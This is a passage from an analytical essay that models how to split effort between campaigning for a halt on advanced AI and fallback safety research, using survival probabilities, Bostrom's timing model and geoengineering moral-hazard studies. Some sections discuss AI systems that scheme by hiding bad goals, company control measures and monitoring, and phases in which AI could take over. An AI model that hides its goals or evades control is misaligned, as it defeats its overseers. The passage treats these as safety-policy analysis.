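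One reason to expect c to be smaller than b is that other people would eventually do much of the same research during a long halt, so doing it now only saves time. In the last row of the table, a programme that saved one year out of 20 would raise s from 33.3 to 34.5 percent and H by about half a percentage point. With p at 0.10, that gain in H would raise overall survival by about 0.05 percentage points.

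For some research, c is larger than b. A regulator deciding how to end a halt could insist on a slow or costly safety method that a racing company would refuse, so developing such a method is valuable mostly if there is a halt.

Safer methods can also lead people to go ahead sooner. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, accepting a few percent of AI risk could be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. So spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If a government ends a halt five years early because of better research, some or all of the gain in H is lost.

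### What delay costs

So far, survival has counted for the same whenever and however it comes. But a halt postpones the benefits of advanced AI, and some people would die who might otherwise have lived to enjoy them. Let d be the share of the value of a good outcome that the delay destroys. The survival gap then becomes a value gap:

H(1 − d) − F

A halt is worth having only if d is less than 1 − F/H. In the base case, this limit is 53 percent, so the delay would have to destroy more than half the value of success before a halt became undesirable. For someone who puts F at 0.80, the limit is only 6 percent, so the loss from delay may be decisive for optimists about a race, though it matters little to pessimists.

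The size of d depends mainly on whose lives count. For someone who cares equally about all future generations, a decade is a tiny part of what is at stake, and the main drawback of waiting is exposure to other dangers that aligned superintelligence might remove. McAleese reasons that delay lowers total risk as long as it removes more AI risk each year than the other dangers add. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, compared with his figure of one point a year removed by alignment research.

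Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put humanity's expected lifespan under natural risks alone at a few hundred thousand years or more, and think nuclear and biological weapons might shorten it by one or two orders of magnitude. Even if it were 3,000 years, the annual risk would be only about 0.03 percent. These other dangers would outweigh the benefit of a halt only if the halt were very unproductive or new biological weapons were much worse than these estimates assume.

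### Counting only people alive now

A person-affecting view, in the sense used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. It can favour a halt even when the survival gap is negative.

In an online exchange about pausing AI, one participant supposed that, without a pause, AI had a 55 percent chance of killing everyone within five years and an 82 percent chance within about ten. The participant also supposed that a campaign could win a five-year pause with no AI risk while it lasted, but that the campaign's political side effects would raise the eventual risk to 89 percent. On these figures, the chance of survival is 18 percent without the pause and 11 percent with it, so winning the pause lowers the chance of survival by 7 percentage points.

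The other participant converted this into years of life, assuming people have 40 years left on average. The pause delays a 55 percent chance of death by five years, which adds an expected 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 years per person. The extra seven points of later risk subtract 0.07 × 30 = 2.1 years, since about 30 of the 40 years would remain. The pause therefore has a net gain of 0.65 of a year per person, although it makes long-run survival less likely.

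As the second participant said, this assumes that the pause is certain to happen and to work. If the campaign did its political damage whether or not it won, it would need more than a 76 percent chance of success for the gain to outweigh the loss. The result also assumes that survivors live ordinary lifespans. If they could expect to live 1,400 years, seven percentage points of survival probability would be worth 98 years, and the pause's losses would far outweigh its gains.

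The figure of 1,400 years comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it immediately then gives people a longer expected life than never building it if:

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If success would extend remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold falls to 33 percent. Bostrom compares the situation to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

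The 97 percent threshold compares building now with never building, so it is relevant only to a permanent halt. Bostrom's next model allows waiting. Each year of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, while people continue to die at the usual rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times as best for people now alive:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 50%, future discounted at 3% a year |
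|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if research is fast and often pointless if it is very slow. Discounting favors a longer wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that success would add. But if life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now, discounting can favor a shorter wait.

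The base case has a starting risk of 60 percent. If the risk falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, the same calculation gives a best wait of about 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19 percent. Waiting that long raises expected life from 560 years to about 870. So Bostrom's assumptions support a halt of roughly Plan A's length for someone as worried as Kokotajlo.

If H stays at 0.85 and F is 0.40, a halt could last about 32 years before people now alive would do better without it. If F is 0.80, the limit falls to two and a half years.

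Bostrom's model probably overestimates the lives lost to short delays. It sets everyone's yearly risk of death at a constant 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, to match an average of 40 years left to live. But by his count 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. A halt of a few years would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as the model implies. The overestimate shrinks for longer halts, as the people now alive grow old.

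The harm from a halt also depends on which AI it covers. Bostrom estimates that if medicine cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent without superintelligence, a 50-year wait for superintelligence would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. This is a good reason to exempt narrow medical AI, as Barnett and Scher would. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at today's level would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

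In a more detailed version of his model, Bostrom favours moving fairly quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. The best pause often lasts months or a few years. This fits Plan A's late pause better than an immediate strict halt, although researchers must contain a dangerous system while they study it.

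Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and counts an AI apocalypse before he turns 65 among his own prospects. Bostrom says that the calculation does not settle policy, since it leaves out future generations and nobody controls the timing. It also averages over people with conflicting interests, since the old and the sick gain from an earlier launch while a healthy child has time to wait.

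### How much risk extra wealth would justify

Growiec and Prettner count consumption instead of years of life. They imagine a benevolent planner who can either forgo transformative AI and let the economy grow by 1.75 percent a year, or build it and gain much faster growth, with some risk that everyone dies at once. The planner values consumption C according to:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

θ measures risk aversion, and a higher θ means that extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. Death counts as zero. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner tolerates a risk of 0.28 percent if θ is 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. At θ = 1, where the formula becomes the logarithm of consumption, the planner tolerates about 45 percent.

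The tolerance differs so much because utility has a ceiling when θ is above 1. People near that ceiling can gain almost nothing from further growth, but they can still lose everything.

The published thresholds depend on a choice of units. They imply that Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth no more than death, apparently by measuring annual consumption in dollars against a minimum of one dollar. If today's consumption were only 50 times that level, the same equations would have the planner tolerate a risk of about 9 percent at θ = 1.5 and 68 percent at θ = 1. The planner would then still refuse a 60 percent risk at θ = 1.5 but accept it at θ = 1. The figure of 0.28 percent is therefore much less secure than the general point that cautious people should demand a low risk.

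### A halt that never ends

The planner chooses between building and never building, as in Bostrom's simplest calculation, so both can be used to value a permanent halt. The table uses the published settings, sets the value of successful superintelligence at 1, and subtracts the value of racing with F = 0.40.

| What counts | Value of a permanent halt | Advantage over racing |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | 0.03 | −0.37 |
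| Consumption, θ = 1 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Consumption, θ = 1.5 | 0.997 | +0.60 |

A permanent halt is thus disastrous under the first valuation and nearly ideal under the last. A planner with θ = 1.5 would even prefer a permanent halt to a temporary one, because ending the halt brings back a 15 percent risk for very little gain.

Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium on AI could become a de facto "permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever making it permanent. Bans on human cloning and on editing heritable genes have lasted for years with no obvious end. Regulators have a reason to keep extending a ban, because an official who permits a disaster is likely to get more blame than one who delays a cure.

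*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* replies briefly that people will want to unpause once there is real reason to trust the AIs. The prospect of great wealth and longer lives would certainly create pressure to resume, much more than there is to permit cloning. But wanting to resume is not enough if nobody has agreed on what would justify that trust. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the best policy is to launch early if tests go well and wait if they go badly, which a fixed date would not allow. Writing such tests into the agreement would make a permanent halt less likely, as long as governments were willing to act on the results.

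An agreement without an end date need not be permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

A halt may also collapse before it can become permanent. If algorithms keep improving until a superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, no government will be able to enforce a halt forever. Someone who expects most halts to fail within a decade cannot also think a halt is likely to last for centuries.

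For people who count only years of life for those now alive, a halt with H = 0.85 and F = 0.40 is worthwhile unless the chance that it never ends is above about 55 percent, ignoring losses from delay in halts that do end. If F is 0.80, a 6 percent chance is enough to make the halt no longer worthwhile.

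## How each activity changes the odds of the other

The main calculation so far assumes that advocacy changes only the odds of a halt and that fallback work does not affect those odds. But some campaigners think alignment research makes a halt less likely because it makes the danger look manageable. Some alignment researchers think campaigns for a halt damage the safety work inside AI companies. If either group is right, well-meant work could lower the overall chance of survival.

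### Cross-effects and backfire thresholds

Suppose that a unit of advocacy adds a points to the halt odds and also changes fallback survival by y points. A unit of fallback work adds b points to F and also changes the halt odds by z points. Both y and z can be negative. Each unit then changes overall survival by:

Advocacy: a(H − F) + y(1 − p)

Fallback: b(1 − p) + z(H − F)

In the base case, a point of halt odds is worth 0.45 points of survival and a point of F is worth 0.90. Fallback work that adds one point to F therefore does net harm only if it cuts the halt odds by more than two points. Advocacy that adds one point to the halt odds does net harm only if it cuts F by more than half a point. The two-point threshold is the break-even ratio again, and the half-point threshold is its reciprocal, so both depend heavily on F:

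| Fallback survival (F) | Loss of halt odds that cancels a one-point gain in F | Loss of F that cancels a one-point gain in halt odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 points | 0.89 points |
| 0.40 | 2.0 points | 0.50 points |
| 0.80 | 18 points | 0.06 points |

People who expect a race to go badly should worry more about fallback work that makes a halt less likely, and people who expect it to go well should worry more about campaigns that disrupt safety work. Halt odds of 10 percent cannot fall by 18 points, so a programme that raised F from 0.80 to 0.81 would still raise overall survival slightly, from 80.5 to 81 percent, even if it destroyed every chance of a halt.

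A cross-effect can change which activity is better long before it makes either one harmful. Provided that fallback work adds more to F than advocacy does, advocacy is the better use of a year when:

(a − z)/(b − y) > (1 − p)/(H − F)

Suppose someone could spend a year either campaigning, which would add 0.3 points to the halt odds, or doing research, which would add 0.1 points to F. Without cross-effects, the left-hand side is 3, which is above the base-case ratio of 2, so this person should campaign. If the year of campaigning also cost 0.05 points of F, the left-hand side would fall to 2 and the two options would tie. If instead the year of research cost 0.05 points of halt odds, the left-hand side would rise from 3 to 3.5.

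### Reassurance and the evidence from climate policy

Insurance can make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A homeowner with fire insurance has less reason to clear dry brush from around the house. Similarly, voters and politicians who hear that AI companies have alignment teams and emergency plans may see less need for a treaty.

There seems to be no experiment on this for AI, but there are several for climate change. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. It doesn't remove greenhouse gases, so its researchers generally regard it as a supplement to cutting emissions. Critics fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions. In this comparison, geoengineering corresponds to the fallback and emissions cuts to the halt.

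Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 people in Germany €10 each. They could keep the money or spend it on €1 carbon offsets, each of which paid for a cut of 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. One group first read a short text on climate change and bought 4.00 offsets on average. A second group read a longer text on climate change and bought 4.22. A third read about climate change and geoengineering and bought 4.59. These differences could easily be due to chance, but after adjusting for people's attitudes and backgrounds, the researchers estimated that reading about geoengineering added about 0.8 offsets. In the geoengineering group, 42 percent said the text made them more alarmed about climate change, and 3 percent said it made them less alarmed.

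The evidence for the increase is not very strong. The increase appears only after the adjustment, and people answered some of the attitude questions after reading the texts, which may have influenced their answers. The researchers also left out 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, most of them for going through the material too fast to have read it. But there is no sign of the drop that critics feared, even among people who thought geoengineering would work.

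Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran a larger test with 2,284 Americans. They advertised it as a study of current topics so that participants would not guess its purpose. Everyone read three short texts, two of which were the same for all participants. The third was about geoengineering, ordinary climate policy or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts and could donate it to a charity.

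| Outcome | Geoengineering text | Climate policy text | Racism text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

The geoengineering text had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes. For donations, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out a change of more than five percentage points, which is a third of the share who gave anyway. Judging by the standard error they report, the data are still consistent with a fall of nearly three points, or about 18 percent of all donors. If halt odds of 10 percent fell in the same proportion, they would drop by 1.8 points, close to the two-point threshold. The experiment makes a large reassurance effect unlikely, but it cannot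 show that the effect is small enough to ignore.

In the largest study, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner used Facebook advertisements to show about 340,000 users messages from an American environmental group. They counted how many users "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. In the first of three experiments, describing geoengineering as part of a "rational" or "sensible" climate policy did not significantly change the number of likes. An angry message that called geoengineering an excuse by oil companies drew fewer likes from environmentally minded liberals, and more from conservatives, than a similar message that didn't mention geoengineering. Wagner remarked in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) on "just how persistent our nonfinding of no moral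 hazard appears to be".

The newsletter experiment fits that description less well. Among liberals, 2.06 percent signed up after a message about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89 to 1.25 percent after messages about geoengineering, which is 39 to 57 percent lower. Sign-ups among moderates also fell, from 1.34 percent to about 0.9 percent. Merk and Wagner accept that this is crowding out. But the message with the lowest sign-up rate among liberals offered little reassurance, since it told readers not to let geoengineering distract them from cutting emissions. The same messages did not reduce likes among liberals. Readers may simply have found an unfamiliar technology a poor reason to subscribe to a newsletter.

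Other researchers have used group games in which players pay to prevent a simulated disaster. Cherry and colleagues found in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* that players invested more in cutting emissions, on average, when geoengineering was available. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) gave one player in each group the role of policymaker. According to Kline (2022), in *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering*, the other players did not cut back when geoengineering was available, but policymakers were reluctant to use it because they expected the other players to do so. The AI equivalent would be a donor who refuses to fund a useful fallback plan because they wrongly expect it to make others complacent.

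How a message describes a backup plan seems to matter more than whether it mentions one. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite an American study by Raimi and colleagues in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for emissions cuts, though how much depended on the description. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* reports that researchers found no such effect when they presented geoengineering neutrally, as something that would add to emissions cuts and carry its own risks. An AI company that announces it has alignment under control is therefore more likely to weaken support for a halt than a researcher who describes a fallback plan and its chances of failure.

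The comparison with AI is limited in several ways. Geoengineering sounds alarming, and Merk and her co-authors think participants who read about it bought offsets partly to make sure nobody would ever need it, whereas AI safety work sounds comforting. The experiments also compared people who had just learned of a backup with people who had not. Most people who follow AI already know that companies do safety research, so one more project should reassure them less. Finally, a short text cannot reproduce what happens when a backup starts to work and the visible harm decreases.

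The subjects were also ordinary people, while a halt would depend on political leaders and on companies with a lot to lose. Merk and colleagues say their results do not cover policymakers or interest groups. Wagner himself, in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, calls crowding out "clearly real" and expects vested interests to use geoengineering as another reason to do too little about emissions. AI companies could use alignment research the same way to lobby against a halt, and we can't tell from a null result in a survey of the public how well that would work.

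### Visible problems and hidden ones

Fallback work could make a halt less likely even if it reassured nobody. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI system, or let anyone else release it, while such a problem is obviously unsolved. They may go ahead despite illegible problems, which are obscure or easy to overlook. Solving a legible problem therefore removes one of the few things holding development back and leaves less time to find and solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little or even negative value for preventing catastrophe.

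In the comments on Dai's post, a reader who broadly agreed said they did not worry much about unfounded confidence. The argument does not strictly depend on such confidence. Leaders could be as nervous as before and still go ahead, because the problem they had been waiting for somebody to solve is gone.

The weak point is the assumption that leaders wait. Companies have released models that users can trick into helping with things the companies forbid, and competition might lead them to release a system with a known 20 percent chance of disaster. Researchers disagree most about work to prevent scheming, in which an AI system hides bad goals and works towards them when it can. Some think this work is clearly valuable, because they doubt that anyone would stop development to wait for a solution. Others suspect that it is harmful, because scheming might otherwise become obvious enough to make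 governments stop development.

This disagreement depends on how likely a halt is and how much each outcome would improve the chance of survival. In a rough example, that chance is 0.30 if companies deploy scheming systems, 0.50 if they deploy systems that do not scheme but have other, hidden faults, and 0.85 if there is a halt. If solving scheming would remove any prospect of a halt, solving it is harmful only when leaving it unsolved would bring a halt with a probability above 36 percent. If the halt would be brief and raise survival only to 0.60, the probability would have to be above 67 percent. Few people think any single unsolved problem is that likely to stop AI development, so on these numbers the work is worth doing. But if survival without scheming were only 0.35, because the hidden faults are nearly as deadly, solving scheming would be harmful once the chance of a full halt exceeded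 about 9 percent.

Studying an obscure problem may be useful mainly because it brings the problem to leaders' attention. Once they understand it and would wait for a solution, there is less reason to solve it quickly. But problems become visible gradually, and researchers often show others that a problem exists by trying to solve it.

### The thermostat argument

Another argument, which gained force after the Hugging Face incident, is that society's safety effort works like a thermostat. When AI systems misbehave in public, companies and governments worry more and put more effort into safety. The extra effort reduces misbehaviour, people worry less, and the effort falls again. It tends to settle at the level that seems adequate given the visible warning signs. That level may be far too low, since scheming systems give no warning.

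Companies' commercial interests have a similar effect. A company gains from safety research that protects its reputation and prevents lawsuits or new regulation over its products. It keeps funding such research until another dollar would earn more spent on building better models. A donor who pays for the same research mostly saves the company money.

If the thermostat works this way, fallback work does less good than it appears to and can more easily do net harm. A year of research that would add 0.1 points to F if nobody else reacted would have to cut the halt odds by more than 0.2 points to do net harm. But if other people respond by withdrawing effort worth 80 percent of that improvement, the research adds only 0.02 points to F, and cutting the halt odds by 0.04 points cancels the gain.

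The argument also gives a reason to expect such losses, because fewer incidents mean fewer occasions for governments to act. Kokotajlo's forecasts give a rough idea of the scale. He raised his estimate for Plan A by three points after the Hugging Face incident. If the incident caused the whole change, then safety work that prevented it would have lowered the odds of a halt by three points, and would have had to raise F by more than 1.5 points to compensate. The true figure might be higher, because he also moved seven points from the race at full speed to outcomes other than Plan A. It might be lower, because another incident would probably have followed soon, and because his change may partly reflect what he learned about how people react to incidents.

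People who accept the argument divide the future into three phases. In the first, AI systems cannot take over even if nobody restrains them. In the second, they could take over if unrestrained, but control measures such as monitoring and limited permissions prevent it. In the third, no control measure is enough, and survival depends on whether the systems' goals are good. On this view, it is better not to use control measures in the first phase, so that small disasters happen in public, but they are essential in the second.

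That advice is risky, because nobody knows when the second phase begins. In the base case, raising the odds of a halt by three percentage points raises the odds of survival by 1.35 points. An extra 3 percent chance of an immediate takeover would cancel that gain, because it would remove 3 percent of a 44.5 percent chance of survival. Companies also need time to install controls and find the faults in them, and the incidents would hurt people. The thermostat is a better reason for donors to avoid work that companies would pay for anyway than for companies to leave out safeguards.

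The strength of this effect is also unknown. Safety effort responds late and unevenly to warnings, and governments may underreact to one incident and overreact to another. Safety research is also not all interchangeable. Someone who takes a safety job at an AI company and cares about catastrophe may do things that a replacement would not, such as refusing to train away the signs of a problem without fixing its cause.

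### Fallback work that helps a halt

By the same arguments, some fallback work raises the odds of a halt. Researchers who catch an AI system deceiving its developers give campaigners better evidence than any thought experiment. Safety tests can raise the odds further if governments adopt a checkpoint system like the one Rodriguez describes. Such a rule may be easier to pass than an immediate stop because nobody has to give up anything yet, but it is useless without tests that people trust.

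Researchers who work out clear conditions for ending a halt could also win over governments that fear a permanent ban. Monitoring equipment that engineers build during a race would help enforce a treaty.

The likely effect on the halt odds therefore varies with the kind of work:

| Fallback work | Effect on warning signs | Likely effect on halt odds |
|---|---|---|
| Training models out of visible misbehaviour | Removes them | Lower |
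| Control measures inside companies | Keeps incidents small and private | Lower |
| Tests that reveal dangerous behaviour | Adds evidence, though companies may quietly fix what the tests find | Probably higher |
| Alignment methods for much stronger systems | Little effect for now | Close to zero |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | None | Higher |

These signs are judgements that no experiment has confirmed, and work with a negative sign can still be worth doing. Control measures might lower the probability of a halt by a fraction of a percentage point and still be well worth having if they prevented a takeover in even a few of the futures without a halt.

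### How campaigns could weaken safety work

Most arguments about how advocacy affects companies date from 2023, when people in AI safety debated whether to campaign publicly for a pause.

Critics of public campaigns expected them to lead companies to focus on looking safe. The most valuable alignment research is technical and hard to explain, so a company under public pressure might move money from it to projects that make good announcements. In the extreme case, compliance and public relations staff would replace the safety team and do the minimum that regulators and customers demanded. For people who think the best alignment research happens inside the leading companies, this loss could outweigh everything a campaign achieved.

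Governments might also choose rules because they look good rather than because they work. Critics pointed to environmental policy, where public pressure produced bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power. In AI, campaigners often criticise the common practice of training models on people's ratings of their answers. If governments made that method very burdensome, companies might let AI systems improve themselves instead, which could be much more dangerous. A loud campaign might also make AI safety a partisan issue and block modest rules that politicians would otherwise have passed quietly. That would reduce F and might also reduce the odds of a halt.

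Campaigns can affect people as well as budgets. Protests outside the most careful company put it at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. One safety researcher said the campaigns of the time were demoralising because they drew attention by telling the public that work like his was not helping. If people who worry about catastrophe resign or never apply, the people hired instead may worry less. Scott Alexander makes a related criticism of campaigns for unilateral stopping.

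Even a small loss can matter. Suppose a campaign adds one point to the odds of a halt, but also drives enough safety-minded staff out of one company to lower the chance of survival by two points in futures where that company leads. If it leads in 30 percent of the futures without a halt, F falls by 0.6 points. This exceeds the half-point threshold in the base case, so the campaign does slightly more harm than good. The campaign would still be worthwhile with the same losses if F were 0.05, but if F were 0.80, the harm would be about 11 times as large as the benefit.

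Advocates doubt that companies punish everyone in AI safety for what a few protesters do, and they cite the campaigns for farm animals. The Humane League, an animal welfare group, campaigned against the meat producer Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, welcomed Tyson's investment in a company developing them. Radical groups may make moderate ones more welcome, since a company would rather negotiate with somebody reasonable.

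The example shows that pressure and cooperation can coexist, but it is an optimistic comparison for AI because animal campaigners could name exactly what they wanted, such as larger cages or none. Nobody can yet write an equally clear demand for alignment, so a company could satisfy the public without making its systems any safer. Campaigners could reduce this risk by asking for things outsiders can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to safety or access for independent evaluators.

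### How campaigns could strengthen the fallback

A campaign for a halt may also make a race less deadly. A company that fears regulation has a stronger reason to spend money on safety, publish its risk assessments or give independent evaluators access to its models. A demand for a complete stop can make a licensing system look moderate. Campaigns can also make developers responsible for showing that a system is safe before they build it, rather than leaving critics to show that it is dangerous.

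Even weak rules can cause long delays. Since 1970, American law has required federal agencies to describe the likely environmental effects of major projects before starting them. Supporters of a pause cite an estimate that a full assessment takes 3.4 years on average. A comparable requirement for large training runs would fall far short of a halt, but even a one-year delay could matter if alignment researchers used it well. The delay could also help a rival country without the requirement.

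The largest benefit of campaigning for a halt may be that it makes partial slowdowns more likely. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of survival at 0.25 at full speed and 0.60 under a cap on company risk. Each percentage point of probability that moves from the race to the cap therefore adds 0.35 points to the chance of survival, while a point that moves from the race to a halt adds 0.60. If a campaign made a cap two points more likely for every point it added to the odds of a halt, it would do more good through the cap than through the halt.

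This is only likely if campaigners let politicians accept the smaller measure. If they denounce every compromise, they may lose the cap without winning the halt. But a cap could also leave nobody pressing for more. Organisations can divide the work, with one publicly demanding a halt while another helps legislators draft a cap. This also protects the drafters' reputation with companies and officials if the public campaign goes badly.

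Companies that hire lobbyists to defeat a halt can just as easily use them against a cap or a reporting rule. So the campaign's effect on F depends on whether it creates more support for modest rules than opposition to them. The public's distrust of AI companies may help campaigners, even if the companies outspend them.

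## From marginal values to a division of effort

The break-even ratio identifies the better use of one more year of work, but how to divide a thousand years of work depends on how quickly each activity runs out of good opportunities.

Suppose that both activities have constant returns, so that each year of advocacy adds 0.003 points to the halt odds and each year of fallback work adds 0.001 points to fallback survival, however much work has already been done. In the base case (p = 0.10, H = 0.85, F = 0.40), a thousand years of advocacy then add 1.35 points to overall survival, a thousand years of fallback work add 0.9, and an even split of the thousand years adds about 1.1. All the effort should therefore go to the better activity, even if it is only slightly better.

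Most activities have diminishing returns. Campaigners approach the most sympathetic legislators first, and researchers start with the most promising projects. As more effort goes into the better activity, the value of another year of work there falls until it equals the value of another year in the other. From then on, effort should go to both, in proportions that keep the two marginal values equal.

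### Advocacy's share under diminishing returns

A convenient assumption is that each doubling of effort adds the same number of points. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that this is roughly right for problems of unknown difficulty. If a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 years of work, going from 10 years to 20 is about as likely to solve it as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra year is therefore worth half as much when twice as many years have already gone into the problem.

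Let w be advocacy's share of a fixed total. Suppose also that the two activities are equally strong, meaning that doubling either one adds the same number of points to its own probability. Apart from constants, advocacy then adds g ln w to p, and fallback work adds g ln(1 − w) to F. Multiplying each by the worth of a point gives the part of overall survival that depends on the split:

g[(H − F) ln w + (1 − p) ln(1 − w)]

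This is largest when the marginal values are equal:

(H − F)/w = (1 − p)/(1 − w)

Solving for w gives advocacy's share:

w = (H − F)/((H − F) + (1 − p))

In the base case this is 0.45/1.35, or one third. It rises to 47 percent for someone who puts F at 0.05 and falls to 5 percent for someone who puts F at 0.80.

The rule treats p and F as fixed in the weights, although the effort is meant to change them. The error is small unless the effort is extremely successful. If the effort raised p to 0.15 and F to 0.50, the new weights would give advocacy 29 percent instead of 33.

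Other kinds of diminishing returns lead to different shares. If the gain from each activity grows with the square root of effort, the marginal values are equal when (1 − w)/w, the ratio of fallback work to advocacy, is the square of the break-even ratio. The break-even ratio is 2 in the base case, so fallback work gets four times as much effort as advocacy, which gets 20 percent. If each doubling of effort instead adds the same amount to the log-odds of a halt or of surviving without one, advocacy gets 16 percent.

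| Fallback survival (F) | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.40 | 33% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 0.3% | 3% |

Square-root returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic ones, so they favour the better activity more heavily. More generally, if gains grow as effort raised to a power η, the ratio of fallback work to advocacy is the break-even ratio raised to the power 1/(1 − η). Cook and Corlouer guessed in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) that η is about 0.2 for buying influence over AI development and 0.3 for research. Values from 0.2 to 0.3 would give advocacy 27 to 30 percent of effort in the base case.

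The assumption of equal strength matters more than the shape of the curve. Under logarithmic returns, advocacy's share is 60 percent if doubling advocacy adds three times as many points as doubling fallback work, and 14 percent if it adds a third as many. Nobody has measured this ratio, so the one-third share for advocacy under equal strength is only a starting point.

A moderately wrong split does little harm. Suppose returns are logarithmic and advocacy should get one third of the effort. Dividing effort equally is then as bad as wasting 5.5 percent of the budget. Giving advocacy only 10 percent is as bad as wasting 18 percent of the budget, and giving it only 5 percent is as bad as wasting a third. Whether the share should be 30 or 40 percent is therefore hardly worth arguing about, but it is worth checking that neither side gets far too little.

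A budget can also be too small for diminishing returns to have begun. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of how prepared people are. They varied the budget around a baseline of $4 billion and scored each result by the chance of success, with a discount for later years. Raising the budget from $4 million to $40 million added 1.3 points to the score. The next tenfold increase added 4.8 points, the next 22.5, and the last, to $40 billion, 35.1. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase would have added the same number of points.

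On the early part of such a curve, spreading effort can be a mistake. If a verification system and a new alignment method each need 600 years of work before they are useful, a group with 1,000 years to spend should finish one. Giving 500 years to each would make their marginal values equal, at zero, but leave both unusable.

### Why this differs from spreading investments

Investors hold many different shares because they dislike risk. Losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help, so they may accept a lower average return to reduce their chance of ruin.

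That reasoning fails when the aim is the highest chance of survival. Suppose one programme would raise that chance by one percentage point, and another would raise it by either zero or three points with equal probability. The second is better because its average gain is 1.5 points. Its greater uncertainty does not matter, because humanity either survives or it does not, and the two possible gains combine into a single probability of survival. A donor with this aim therefore has no reason to fund both halt campaigns and fallback plans just to feel safer.

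One reason to spread effort, besides diminishing returns, is complementarity, which means that each activity makes the other more useful. In the basic formula, each makes the other less useful, because a halt makes fallback survival less relevant and a good fallback makes a halt less urgent. But some people think that survival requires both a halt and a body of alignment research ready to use when it starts. On their view, the chance of survival is the product of two probabilities. If each probability is proportional to the effort spent on it, the product is proportional to w(1 − w), which is largest when effort is split equally, even though neither activity has diminishing returns.

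One activity can also serve both goals. Scott Alexander argues that pursuing a global pause calls for public awareness, informed politicians and verification technology, while surviving without one calls for persuading AI companies to take alignment seriously. Mowshowitz replies that all of these help with both, to different degrees. If he is right, the choice between the two goals is less stark than the formula suggests, and a wrong choice does less harm.

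Cook and Corlouer's model is the closest published model to this calculation. It divides spending between research, which improves people's ability to make AI safe if they control it, and influence, which gives them more control over its development. The split depends heavily on how much research and influence complement each other. In most of their cases, each gets about half. When they make the two perfect substitutes, nearly everything goes to research, which is cheaper under their inputs.

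This is poor evidence for an equal split between fallback work and advocacy, because their category of influence includes friendly contacts inside AI companies, which count as fallback work here. Their model also assumes that no spending can delay advanced AI, so it leaves out the main benefit of campaigning for a halt. They thought influence would get a larger share if it could extend the final warning period before advanced AI.

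The remaining reason to spread effort is to learn which activity works better. A funder who does not know whether campaigns work can pay for a few, measure the results and then decide where to put the rest of the money. Even with constant returns, a small trial of the apparently worse activity can be worthwhile, but only if a good result could come in time to change what the funder does next.

### The movement's split and one person's choice

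The one-third share applies to everyone's work combined. It would be a mistake for each person to spend a third of their time campaigning, or for each small donor to give a third of their money to advocacy.

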